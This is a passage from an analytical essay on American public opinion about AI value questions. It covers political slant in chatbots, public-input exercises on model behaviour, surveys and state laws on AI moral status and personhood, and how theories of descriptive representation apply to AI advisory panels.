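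The order covers only what the government buys, and Trump states in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private marketplace. It combines an argument about political bias with an older Republican reluctance to regulate business. Critics could see the government itself as the free-speech problem. In *AI's Political Architecture*, published on the Free Systems site, the political scientist Andrew Hall notes that the administration has not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid sliding into government censorship.

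Hall had already tried to measure how Americans see that bias. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of pairs of answers, without revealing which models had written them, and collected 180,126 judgments.

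Many Democrats as well as Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. People in both parties saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. If perceived slant depended only on a person's own politics, Democrats would have seen the same answers as leaning right. The result is fairly strong evidence that partisans can recognize the same slant, although it does not show that they object to it equally, since a Democrat may notice that an answer leans left and consider it correct.

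When the researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw them as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the instruction reduced perceived left-leaning bias particularly among Republicans. Republicans therefore seem to have had more reason to want a change, which would follow from the old dispute over liberal bias in the media, but both parties could recognize the new answers as more neutral.

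How much slant a test finds also depends on how the researcher asks. *The Washington Post* tested ChatGPT with instructions that limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic repeated the test and got similar results. When he removed the word limit, the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. When he also removed the rest of the instructions, which required writing at a ninth-grade level, it fell to 34%.

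Findings also differ on which models are the most slanted. The Polarization Research Lab reports that people found OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral, while a later round of Hall's work on newer models, described at Free Systems, put Elon Musk's Grok furthest to the left. So people's views of a company's politics may be a poor guide to how they judge its chatbot's answers when they don't know the source.

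Westwood and his co-authors point out that their topics mostly involve conflicts between values that facts cannot resolve. It is unclear what a neutral answer on such topics would be. Fisher and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Large-Scale Human Evaluation of AI Responses* (2026), argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Presenting two sides of a question requires choosing which two to present and how much room to give a minority view.

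Democrats and Republicans agree on the most directly political question in YouGov's surveys. In April, 75% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans would forbid AI tools from recommending how people should vote, compared with 74% and 78% in January. A rule against endorsing candidates is easy to apply because both sides can tell when a chatbot has broken it. Answers about abortion, immigration or crime are harder cases because they can push a voter in one direction without recommending how to vote.

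### Asking people to judge actual answers

Polls about rules miss these cases, so some AI companies have asked the public for more detailed input. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes, and the groups agreed on most of the proposals. Some proposals conflicted, including one that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

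That conflict closely resembles the scale from individualist to communitarian values in the nanotechnology experiment, which is some evidence that people bring older values to questions about chatbots. But the software formed the two groups from the votes, so they were bound to vote differently. They need not match any party, religion or age group, and nobody belongs to them outside the exercise. In Bartolini's terms, the members of each group shared an outlook but had no organization and perhaps no common social position.

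In an exercise published in August 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where the best behavior was open to dispute. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and scored the answers against written criteria. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec and compared the two rankings.

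On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, and fairness and objectivity. The gaps were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories, subjects on which Americans have fought over free speech for decades. The disagreement showed up when people judged actual answers, while YouGov's respondents, who judged short descriptions, agreed more easily.

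The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds if OpenAI compared answers in pairs, because two people ranking at random would then agree half the time. The ranking model was also trained on data about human preferences, which, as the researchers acknowledge, probably brought its judgments closer to those of the participants. All the participants could read English, and they could disagree only about the subjects OpenAI chose for the prompts.

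The exercise also cannot show which groups disagree. OpenAI looked for preferences shared across the whole pool and left disagreement among participants for later research. The researchers say some disagreements reflect cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone. But a participant in Kenya and one in Texas may disagree about sexual content for different reasons than two Texans would. Comparing the answers by religion, age and party would test whether the speech gaps follow old divides, at least among the American participants. OpenAI has released its data for other researchers.

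Nearly nine in ten Americans in YouGov's survey would forbid AI tools to give instructions for self-harm or encourage it. Even a simple rule against encouraging self-harm can require judgment, because a chatbot could follow it exactly and still answer an innocent-sounding question from someone in danger. An OpenAI researcher who read the project's participants' comments on one conversation inferred that they would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. An automated method that looked for patterns in the same material missed this.

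OpenAI's staff made the final decisions. They adopted some of the changes that the responses suggested, postponed others and declined some for reasons of principle or feasibility. They were less willing to change the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec. They also weighed risks that participants could not have seen in a single conversation, such as whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. Participants had judged each answer on its own, so a person who was relaxed about erotica may not have considered how the same rule would affect children. OpenAI concluded that it needed more deliberation and expert input before making larger changes.

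The company had moved toward more permissive rules before this exercise. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* committed it to users' "intellectual freedom" to explore and debate with AI without arbitrary restrictions, while keeping guardrails against real harm. Both sides of the free-speech dispute could accept that commitment, since it doesn't specify which restrictions are arbitrary or which harms are real.

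Refusals can also set a company against the government. In March 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense argued publicly over what the military could do with Anthropic's AI. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep it out of autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026), 44% said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25% said the military should be able to use them any way it wants. Nearly a third took neither position. Either view could come from older beliefs about the armed forces, surveillance or corporate power, and those beliefs can conflict. For example, someone who distrusts both the Pentagon and technology companies has to decide which should have the final say over what the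 AI refuses.

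## Do religion and politics already shape views on AI moral status?

Whether a machine could have moral status looks like the newest of the AI value questions, but people may answer it by reusing views they already hold about animals, companies or the unborn. They have argued for centuries about which beings matter morally. The question looks new because it concerns whether people could wrong a product, while disputes over companion chatbots and refusals concern what a product may do to people. No church or party has a long record of answering it, and no agreed test shows whether a machine feels anything.

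Moral status is different from legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. A company can own property and defend a lawsuit, although nobody thinks it feels pain. A dog feels pain, and cruelty laws protect it, but American law treats it as property. An AI system could end up with either status or neither.

### Three older disputes

The dispute over animals is about suffering. People who gave up meat because pigs can suffer have a reason to care about any machine that can suffer too. But those who believe humans have a special place above other creatures can support kindness to animals without granting them rights, and can take the same view of AI.

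The dispute over corporations is about convenience and power. In 2010, the conservative majority on the US Supreme Court protected companies' political spending as free speech in *Citizens United*, and Democratic politicians have campaigned to reverse the decision. If people think of an AI system as a kind of company, its inner life is irrelevant, and they will ask who gains when it can sign contracts or take the blame for an accident.

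Abortion raises the question of what makes a being a person. Opponents usually hold that a fetus has full moral status because it is human, whatever it can feel or think at that stage. Many supporters of abortion rights tie moral status to capacities such as awareness. The first principle rules out every machine, however intelligent, while the second leaves open whether a machine could have moral status.

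Each dispute therefore predicts a different line-up of groups.

| Older dispute | What it turns on | Likely to favor standing for AI | Likely to oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Whether the being can suffer | Vegans, animal advocates, many liberals | Farmers, hunters, people who rank humans above other creatures |
| Corporations | Who gains from legal personhood | Businesses and their Republican allies | Critics of corporate power, many Democrats |
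| Abortion | What makes a being a person | Secular people and liberals | Religious conservatives |

Opposition to abortion could also predict more concern for AI. Some opponents of abortion argue that anyone unsure whether a fetus is a person should not risk killing it. Researchers who worry about AI welfare reason similarly. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument that a realistic possibility of subjective experience is enough to require precautions on the system's behalf. A religious conservative who accepts the argument about the fetus could reject it for AI only if they were certain that a machine cannot have experiences, or that its experiences would not matter.

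### What Americans say about sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, an American research group that hopes to widen the range of beings people care about, runs the longest series of surveys on the subject. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey covered 3,500 American adults in three waves: 1,232 in late 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in a supplement between May and July 2023. The researchers balanced each sample to match the census on age, gender, region, race, education and income. They defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

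In the first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), support was lower for greater commitments.

| Statement | Agreed in 2021 (%) |
|---|---|
| Sentient AI should have protection from people who would deliberately cause it pain | 82 |
| AI should be subservient to humans | 80 |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 75 |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AI | 59 |
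| The development of sentient AI should be banned | 58 |
| Sentient AI belongs in the moral circle | 48 |
| Sentient AI should have legal rights | 37 |
| The welfare of AI is one of the most important social issues | 30 |

In 2023, 71% of Americans who gave an opinion said that sentient AI deserves respect, and 38% supported legal rights. The shares of all Americans who agree are lower, because these percentages leave out people who chose "no opinion".

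In May 2024, Dreksler and her co-authors put similar questions to 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Strong majorities of both groups thought that an AI system with subjective experience should have responsibilities, such as honesty and accountability for its actions. Respondents leaned toward some protections, including care like that given to pets, but were least willing to grant autonomy and civil or political rights such as voting. The public supported protecting such a system far less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses.

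People would give AI duties and little political voice, roughly as they treat companies, but they also agreed that it should receive care, which nobody proposes for a company. Neither the corporate nor the animal analogy fully fits these views.

### Can people hold these answers together?

In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 71% thought sentient AI deserved respect and 62% wanted to ban its development. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third held both opinions. These opinions are compatible, since someone can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still insist on treating the existing ones well. A person who expects humans to exploit sentient machines also has a good moral reason to oppose creating them.

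Other combinations of views are harder to reconcile. In 2021, at least 55% of respondents must have agreed both that sentient AI deserves respect and that AI should be subservient to humans. Someone could hold both views by thinking that AI should obey humans as a soldier obeys an officer who respects him. It is hard to tell whether respondents had thought this through, because "respect" is easy to endorse in a survey. At least a quarter of respondents would respect sentient AI without including it in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account.

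Consistency also doesn't show that an opinion is firm. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that public opinion changed little after ChatGPT came out. Only nine of the 93 items and indices it compared differed significantly between 2021 and 2023. But the survey sampled different people each time, so its steady totals could hide many individuals changing sides, as Converse found among his respondents.

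Support for a ban depends on how and where researchers ask. It was 62% in the main 2023 survey and 69% in the supplement, which began as the main survey was ending. The question appeared among others about morality in the main survey, but among questions about danger in the supplement, which is described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). Thinking about extinction first may well make a ban more attractive.

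Support for a ban stood at 66% by the end of 2024, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. They ran the survey at the same time with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and only 57% of them supported a ban. The Prolific respondents were more liberal, more educated and more familiar with AI, but these differences did not reliably explain the gaps between the two samples.

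Dreksler and her co-authors found much less support for an outright government ban on AI with subjective experience, with 31% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. Among people who took a side, 43% were in favor, compared with 66% in the AIMS survey a few months later. Both figures leave out the undecided, so that cannot explain the difference. The wording might, because the AIMS question proposed a global ban on "sentience in robots/AIs" and the other was about a government ban. Opinions on abortion also shift with the wording, but a 23-point difference between two questions this similar suggests that many people were deciding as they answered.

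People are also divided or unsure about whether AI is, or could be, sentient. In the 2024 AIMS sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already exists, 45% did not and 38% weren't sure. Only 35% thought it could ever exist, so many people who want to ban sentient AI doubt that it is possible or aren't sure. In a survey by Dreksler and her co-authors, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. AI researchers' median estimates were 1%, 25% and 70%.

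A deeper problem is that nearly all these questions require respondents to assume the disputed fact. Americans on both sides of the abortion dispute agree that killing an innocent person is wrong but disagree about whether a fetus is one. A survey that asked only how to treat persons would find consensus. Similarly, the 71% who say sentient AI deserves respect could disagree bitterly about whether a particular chatbot is sentient.

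Dreksler and her co-authors came closer to that dispute by asking how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%. Its median estimate of the chance that such an AI would exist by 2100 was 60%, so even people who accept the principle may never think that a real system meets the standard. The public was also unsure whether science could settle the question, with a median estimate of 60% for the chance that anyone could tell.

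### How much do politics and religion predict?

Views on animals are the best-supported parallel so far. In the first AIMS wave, people who showed more moral consideration for animals and the environment tended to show more for sentient AI. A vegan diet and frequent exposure to stories and news about AI were notable predictors of concern. Age and gender were also consistent predictors, while religiosity and political orientation predicted only some of the answers.

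The result for vegans, the most striking finding, is uncertain because it may come from a handful of respondents. Only 0.5% of the 2024 national sample, or five or six people, were vegan, and the share may have been similar in 2021. The link with concern for animals is more reliable because everyone answered those questions. But that link is unlikely to create a social divide by itself, since neither American party represents animal advocates against the other.

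Political orientation and religion were among the more consistent predictors in the 2023 supplement, where they, along with age, gender and exposure to AI, predicted at least five of the eight attitudes the researchers measured. Those attitudes included trust in AI and fear of extinction as well as concern for AI's welfare, so the change from 2021 doesn't show that views on AI's moral status had become more political or religious.

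The 2024 comparison between the two samples gives a rough idea of how much politics matters. On a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, the national sample averaged 0.31 points more conservative than the Prolific one. The researchers estimated that this difference lowered the national sample's average by about 0.05 points on a seven-point index of how well people should treat sentient AI. Dividing 0.05 by 0.31 gives 0.16 points for each step toward the conservative end, so a very conservative person would score about two-thirds of a point below a very liberal one.

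The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.6 points on support for policies that protect sentient AI, and less than 0.1 on caution, which includes support for a ban. Liberals seem somewhat more willing than conservatives to protect sentient AI, but about as keen to prevent it. The gap on protection fits the animal and abortion analogies and counts against the corporate one, which predicts that conservatives will be more open to AI personhood.

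Even so, answers about the treatment of sentient AI varied widely within each sample, and by this estimate political orientation would account for only about 1% of that variation. Party and values each explained about as little of the variation in views on AI in general.

If the abortion analogy holds, religious people should be less willing to grant AI moral status. In 2024, 22% of the national sample had no religion, compared with 36% of the Prolific sample, yet the national sample expressed more moral concern for AI. The samples differed in too many other ways for this to show that religion increases concern, but it does not support the prediction.

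Religious beliefs can also point in opposite directions. Christians who believe that only humans are made in God's image have a reason to exclude machines, while Buddhist ethics extends compassion to all sentient beings. In the first AIMS wave, people who held techno-animist beliefs, which attribute a spirit to technology, showed more moral consideration for AI. Comparing people who attend services with people who don't could hide these differences. A better test would be to ask people whether moral status depends on being human or on being able to feel, then check whether their answers predict their views on both abortion and AI.

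People may also divide over whether they fear or trust AI, which has little to do with party or church. In the 2023 supplement, people who saw AI as dangerous tended to be less concerned about its welfare, and people who trusted it or attributed a mind to it tended to be more concerned. Fear may compete with concern because it is hard to sympathize with something that might be deadly. If so, the sides could form around fear of AI, which is found in both parties, and campaigns about its risks could reduce concern for its welfare. The researchers acknowledge that their data show only correlations.

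People who confide in AI don't uniformly support giving it rights either. In September 2025, Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reported the views of 353 adults who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. It found that 38% thought some very advanced AI should have limited rights, 34% thought no AI should have legal rights, and 8% thought advanced AI should eventually have rights similar to humans'. The remaining 20% weren't sure. These users were nearly as divided as anyone else, even though some companion users already call AI a friend.

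### Who has taken sides

Republican legislators have gone further than anyone else in opposing AI personhood. The first state laws against it drew on an older fight over the rights of nature. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 with a similar list. Utah's 2024 law covers AI along with bodies of water, land, plants and animals, and legislators passed it after campaigners proposed legal rights for the Great Salt Lake.

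A legislator who opposed rights for rivers could vote for these laws without having any opinion about machine consciousness. This is good evidence for the old-divide view, because conservatives were adding AI to an existing list of things they thought should not have legal personhood. The laws also undermine the corporate analogy. North Dakota's definition of a person excludes AI and animals but includes organizations, so its legislators evidently saw no contradiction in granting legal personhood to companies but not to machines.

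Newer bills deal with AI more directly. In 2025 the Ohio Republican Thaddeus Claggett introduced one that would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company. Declaring them nonsentient would settle by law the factual question that Americans are least sure about. The Oklahoma and Kentucky bills are based partly on concerns about liability, which don't depend on whether AI is sentient.

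Christian institutions have also ruled out personhood for AI, in documents concerned mainly with human dignity. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican teaches that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it, that only humans are moral agents, and that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles denying that technology should have human worth, dignity or moral agency. Many evangelical leaders signed it.

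Church leaders have answered the question of AI personhood, which resembles abortion, more clearly than the question of AI suffering, which resembles the treatment of animals. Catholic teaching holds that making animals suffer needlessly is contrary to human dignity, although animals are not persons. A Catholic who thought that a machine could suffer might therefore reject AI personhood and still condemn cruelty to the machine.

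The opposing side, which wants AI welfare taken seriously, is small. Its main advocates are academics, a few nonprofit groups and one large AI developer, Anthropic, which has begun to assess whether its models might have welfare. In August 2025 it let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution. Dreksler and her co-authors report that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI business, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". The two companies' disagreement doesn't follow party lines, and neither is asking the government to grant AI rights.

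Organizations have therefore taken positions ahead of the public, mostly against AI rights. Republicans have passed laws and churches have published doctrine, while much of the public is unsure whether sentient AI is possible. No major party or large church is campaigning for AI rights, so the question fails the organization test, which requires opposing positions. The interests at stake are still uncrystallized by Mansbridge's standard.

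Voters have had little reason to divide by party over AI moral status. If leaders begin to argue about it, the analogies they choose could decide who ends up on each side. A campaign about suffering machines would appeal to people who already care about animals. A campaign about personhood might unite religious conservatives in opposition, and one about companies avoiding blame could unite Democrats and Republicans against AI personhood.

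Specialists disagree about how likely such a conflict is. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected forecasts about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. Fifty experts estimated the chance that the rights of such systems would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics. Their median estimate was 37.5%, but the middle half of their answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. The typical expert expected half of citizens to favor basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30% to favor civil rights beyond that. Half is well below the 82% who, in 2021, favored protecting sentient AI from deliberate pain, perhaps because the experts expected many citizens to deny that the machines they encountered could feel pain.

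## When does it matter most to have group members on an AI panel?

A company that wants advice on how its chatbot should behave can invite a few dozen members of the public, give them evidence and time to talk, and ask for recommendations. A panel of that size can't include somebody from every church, occupation and age group. Mansbridge's work on descriptive representation, in which people who share a group's characteristics or experiences represent it, helps decide which groups most need members on the panel. She wrote about elected legislatures, so parts of her argument have to change for a panel.

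### Voting and deliberating

In Mansbridge's account, one of a legislature's two jobs is to settle conflicts between groups that want incompatible things, which it does by counting votes. Each group's side should get votes in proportion to the group's size, but it hardly matters who casts them. If left-handed and right-handed people want different things, for example, a right-handed legislator who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handed voters has enough reason to vote their way.

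The other job is to work out, through discussion, what a policy would do and whom it would help. Outsiders are less reliable at this. A right-handed legislator can learn a good deal about left-handed people by reading and by living with them, but when the discussion raises a point nobody foresaw, only a left-handed member can answer from experience. Mansbridge therefore thinks that left-handers should take part when legislators discuss topics such as the design of surgical instruments.

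Shared experience matters most when interests are uncrystallized, because parties and candidates have not yet taken positions. Voters who can't choose a representative by her platform can choose one who resembles them and expect her to react to a new issue as they would. In 1981, Mansbridge asked a rural Illinois legislator how he knew what his constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. He said they had grown up and worked the same way he had.

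Her best example is from 1993, when Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. Senator Jesse Helms used an amendment to an unrelated bill to try to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun argued vehemently against it, and enough senators changed their votes to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned the patent in her campaign, and no voter would have punished her for missing it, because without her objection the amendment would have passed unnoticed. The senators she persuaded could vote against the flag once they saw the problem, but they lacked the experience that made her notice it.

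Women also raised the subject of marital rape. The Illinois bill on it also required a man accused of rape to show that the woman had consented, when previously she had to show that she had not. Black women had particular reasons to be torn about that change, given the history of lynching, police racism, and different conviction rates for Black and White men. Only one of the 16 members of the commission that proposed the bill was a Black woman, and Mansbridge could not tell how deeply the commission had discussed the problem, if at all.

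### Why one member is not enough

In theory, a discussion needs only one person with the relevant experience, since repeating an insight doesn't make it truer. Mansbridge gives four practical reasons for wanting more. People who share an experience develop new ideas by talking to each other. They may need company before they voice an unpopular view, and others may take the view more seriously when several people hold it. Legislatures do much of their work in committees, and one person can't sit on all of them. Most importantly, members of any group disagree with each other, so one person can't represent all their views.

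Mansbridge illustrates the last point with two Black members of Congress in the 1980s. William Gray chaired the House Budget Committee and did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget. George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat. She thinks a Congress with both men represented Black Americans far better in discussion than a Congress with only one would have.

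Having several members of a group also reduces the risk of essentialism, the assumption that everyone in the group shares the same basic nature. An organizer makes that assumption by seating one Muslim and asking her what Muslims think about companion chatbots. With three Muslims on the panel, the other panelists can hear them disagree.

### What changes on a panel

Mansbridge's reason for letting anyone cast a group's vote on a settled conflict doesn't apply to panels, because panel members don't face reelection. Suppose a panel votes on whether companies may offer romantic chatbots to adults, and churchgoers firmly oppose it. A secular member loses nothing by ignoring them, so churchgoers will get votes in proportion to their numbers only if they hold that proportion of the seats. Even a settled divide is therefore a reason to include members of each group on a panel, mainly for their votes.

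The argument about experience applies to AI panels almost unchanged. Panel members often have less to guide them than legislators do, since they have no platform and may not have thought about the question before they arrive. But Moseley-Braun could act on what she noticed because a senator can fight any amendment. A panel member who is only allowed to answer the organizer's questions could notice something just as important and have no way to raise it. Organizers who choose people for their experience should therefore let them add questions to the agenda.

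A group could send a witness instead of taking a seat, which would be cheaper. This works when the organizer already knows what to ask, but nobody would have thought to call a witness on race for the renewal of a design patent, for example.

Mansbridge's main worry about choosing legislators by lottery is that they would be less able than elected ones. New England town meetings convinced her that ordinary citizens would make a plausible assembly, though not an ideal one. She recommends keeping randomly chosen bodies advisory and experimental, and a panel that only advises a company or government fits that recommendation.

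### Interests that parties leave out

Balancing a panel by party can miss some of what people care about. Voters choose between a few bundles of policies, and an interest that fits none of them can go unrepresented however strongly people feel about it. The political theorist Anne Phillips (1995) argued for group presence partly because of "the exclusions that are inherent in the party-packaging of political ideas".

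Party leaders may avoid an issue like parental leave because it cuts across the usual left–right line and could divide their own supporters. *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) cites research by Anna Catalano Weeks showing that legal gender quotas in wealthy democracies had their greatest effect on such issues, and on the political right.

The need for group members on an AI panel may be clearest when the issue is jobs. Workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties, yet those parties tend to promote AI. A panel balanced by party could include a radical-right voter with a secure job but nobody whose work AI might replace, so it would miss an interest that the parties neglect.

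### Does presence change decisions?

Norwegian child care is a useful test of whether and when group members make a difference. A 1975 reform made local governments responsible for child care, and some provided far more of it than others. In *Descriptive representation, policy outcomes, and municipal day-care coverage in Norway*, Bratton and Ray (2002) compared women's representation with child-care coverage across municipalities in 1975, 1979, 1983, 1987 and 1991. They also asked whether women's presence had the most scope to affect policy in periods of innovation, as Mansbridge's argument implies.

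A study of Norway found that women's representation affected child care coverage, and that the relationship varied over time and with the share of women. We would expect it to change over time if women's presence matters more while an issue is new. But voters in places that elect many women may also want more child care. Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca (2020) treat the Norwegian result as a correlation in their review, *Female Political Representation and Substantive Effects on Policies*.

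Later evidence from Norway is less encouraging. In the early 1990s, the country began requiring more equal numbers of men and women in political decision-making bodies. Benny Geys and Rune Sørensen studied 20 years of local data and found that more women had joined municipal executive boards, but the effects on policy were small, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Meagre policy effects of gender quotas* (2020).

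One explanation is that by then men had come to share more of women's priorities. In surveys of the Swedish parliament, the correlation between how women and men ranked their main political priorities rose from 0.42 in 1985 to 0.74 in 2006, where 1 would mean identical rankings (*Why are gender differences in the Swedish parliament diminishing?*). Replacing a man with a woman changes less when the two already agree on what is important. Women's presence in parliament may have helped cause this convergence. Mansbridge writes that American candidates now often take positions on child care and sexual harassment, issues that once lacked established political positions, because more women hold office.

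The balance between parties matters more once they have adopted an issue. Fiva and co-authors found that a larger left-wing party in local government led to more spending on child care and less on elderly care. That is a good reason to balance a panel on child-care budgets by party today.

The strongest evidence that having group members present matters comes from Bavaria, though it doesn't fit this account neatly. In *Women in Political Bodies as Policymakers*, Baskaran and Hessami (2023) collected data on 3,172 local council elections in 2002, 2008 and 2014. They compared councils where a woman narrowly beat a man for a party's last seat with councils where a man narrowly won. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two kinds of council should otherwise be alike.

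An additional woman on a council sped up the growth of public child care by about 40%, adding 3.6 places a year to an average increase of nine. Her vote was rarely decisive, since councils passed most measures unanimously or by large majorities. But minutes of 7,721 meetings show that her election raised women's speaking rates by 11.8 percentage points and the share of meetings that discussed child care by 7.8 points. This is encouraging for an advisory panel, whose members influence the result mainly by speaking.

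The effect appeared only in councils with few women. Child care was hardly a new issue in Bavaria between 2006 and 2017, and German parents gained a legal right to it in 2013. So how much a group's presence matters may depend as much on how few members it already has in the room as on how new the issue is. Councils that gained a woman also talked more about churches, utilities and street cleaning, so part of the effect may come from livelier discussion in general.

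How members get their seats could also matter. Baskaran and Hessami cite research on Spanish municipalities, where quotas brought more women into office without changing policy. They suggest that colleagues may see women who enter through quotas as tokens. An organizer who reserves panel seats for a group could reduce that risk by not announcing who holds those seats.

The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca report that in developed countries, having more women in office changed parliamentary debates and some specific policies but not overall spending patterns. Most of this research concerns women in elected bodies, whose members serve for years. A panel on chatbot behavior may meet for only a weekend, which would give its members less time to change each other's minds.

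### What can a member bring if the group has no position?

Even if a group has no settled view on an AI value question, its members may bring a useful perspective to a panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarizes political theorist Iris Marion Young's (2000) distinction between three things a representative can represent. Interests are what affect people's prospects in life, such as money and other resources. Opinions are their values, principles and priorities. Perspectives are ways of understanding social life that come from a person's position in it, and they show in the questions people ask.

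A proposal might require companion chatbots to remind users every half hour that they are not talking to a human. Some people who seldom leave home because of a disability may have a stake in it, since a chatbot could be much of their daily conversation. As a group they may have no opinion on it. Ten of them might split evenly, and several might answer differently a month later. But they are more likely than most people to ask whether the reminder could interrupt someone in the middle of a panic attack, or whether users could turn it off. A panel can use those questions even before anyone has decided whether to support the proposal.

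Converse's finding that people's survey answers are unstable is a weaker objection to having group members on a panel than it seems, because someone can be undecided about a rule and still know what it would be like to live under it.

The argument for giving group members a seat requires only that they are likely to notice some things sooner and can tell the other panelists about them. Some people make the stronger claim that only members of a group can know what its members need. The philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024) points out that, if this were true, members couldn't explain those needs to outsiders either. The stronger claim would therefore undermine the argument for giving them a seat.

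### Who authorized the speaker?

A panelist who says "disabled users need this" is speaking for other disabled users as well as describing her own experience. If no organization has spoken for disabled chatbot users, her view may be treated as theirs by default, even though none of them chose her.

The political theorist Michael Saward argues that representation ordinarily involves a would-be representative claiming to know what a group wants or needs, and an audience accepting or rejecting the claim. The claim also influences how members see themselves and whether they think of themselves as a group. Lisa Disch (2021) likewise argues that representatives help create their constituencies as well as reflect them. Users of AI companions have little shared identity now, but a few people who speak well on their behalf could start to change that.

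On this view, a person's authority to speak for a group depends on whether others accept the claim afterward. The danger for an AI panel is that the company that convened it may accept the claim while the people concerned never hear of it. The organizer can publish members' reasons so that others in the group can object, and later survey the group to see whether it agrees. Until then, the report should attribute a statement like this to one user, not to disabled people in general.

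Young warned that anyone who speaks for a group can hide differences within it. Her example is a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Having several members on a panel helps here too, because one can contradict another who claims to speak for the whole group. But being on the panel doesn't make them elected representatives, so an organizer who needs someone with authority to bargain for disabled people should ask organizations that disabled people have joined.

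### How each view would fill the seats

If a dispute over AI behavior follows an existing social divide, its sides are already known, and the organizer should balance the panel by party, religion or class, whichever divides people on that question. If groups have no settled position, this balance adds little to the discussion, and the organizer should look for people the rule would affect.

| State of the question | Who most needs seats | How many |
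|---|---|---|
| Groups have firm, opposing positions | Members of each side of the old divide | In proportion to the population, if the panel votes |
| Parties neglect an interest | People who have that interest, whichever party they support | Several, including some who disagree |
| Few people have a firm position | People with direct experience of the matter | Several, with different experiences |
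| Almost everyone agrees and would still agree on reflection | No group in particular | An ordinary random draw is enough |

A panel that draws on people's experience of AI has to include bad experiences. Current users of companion chatbots probably include many people who enjoy them, so a panel on the subject also needs people who gave them up and relatives of people who came to harm.

If an organizer mistakes an unsettled question for a settled one, balancing the panel by party could encourage members to act as party delegates and look for a party line where none exists. Choosing members by experience on a settled question could leave one side with too few votes and a good reason to reject the result. Organizers who are unsure can draw most of the panel at random, balanced by party, religion and education, and reserve a few seats for people with relevant experience. Some people fit both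 kinds of seat, such as a churchgoing widow who talks to a chatbot.

### When a group distrusts the organizer

Distrust is a separate reason to include members of a group, and it can apply even when everyone knows the group's position. In 1970, supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment knew what they wanted, and Senator Birch Bayh was arguably their most sympathetic ally among progressive senators. He suggested wording modeled on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, but they rejected it as too weak. They distrusted him, and their distrust grew after one of his young male staffers reportedly called them "hysterical".

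Mansbridge thinks Bayh's wording would have removed much of the uncertainty that helped to defeat the amendment. If a powerful progressive woman had been in the Senate, she might have persuaded the amendment's supporters to accept it, or they might have decided together to risk keeping their own wording. This is speculation, but it shows why good communication can depend on who is speaking, even when both people want the same thing.

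Having a representative from one's own group matters more to some groups than to others. In research that Mansbridge cites, Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was Black, but women were no more likely to contact a woman. In her 2023 article, she adds that social class is a growing source of distrust because few legislators now come from working-class backgrounds.

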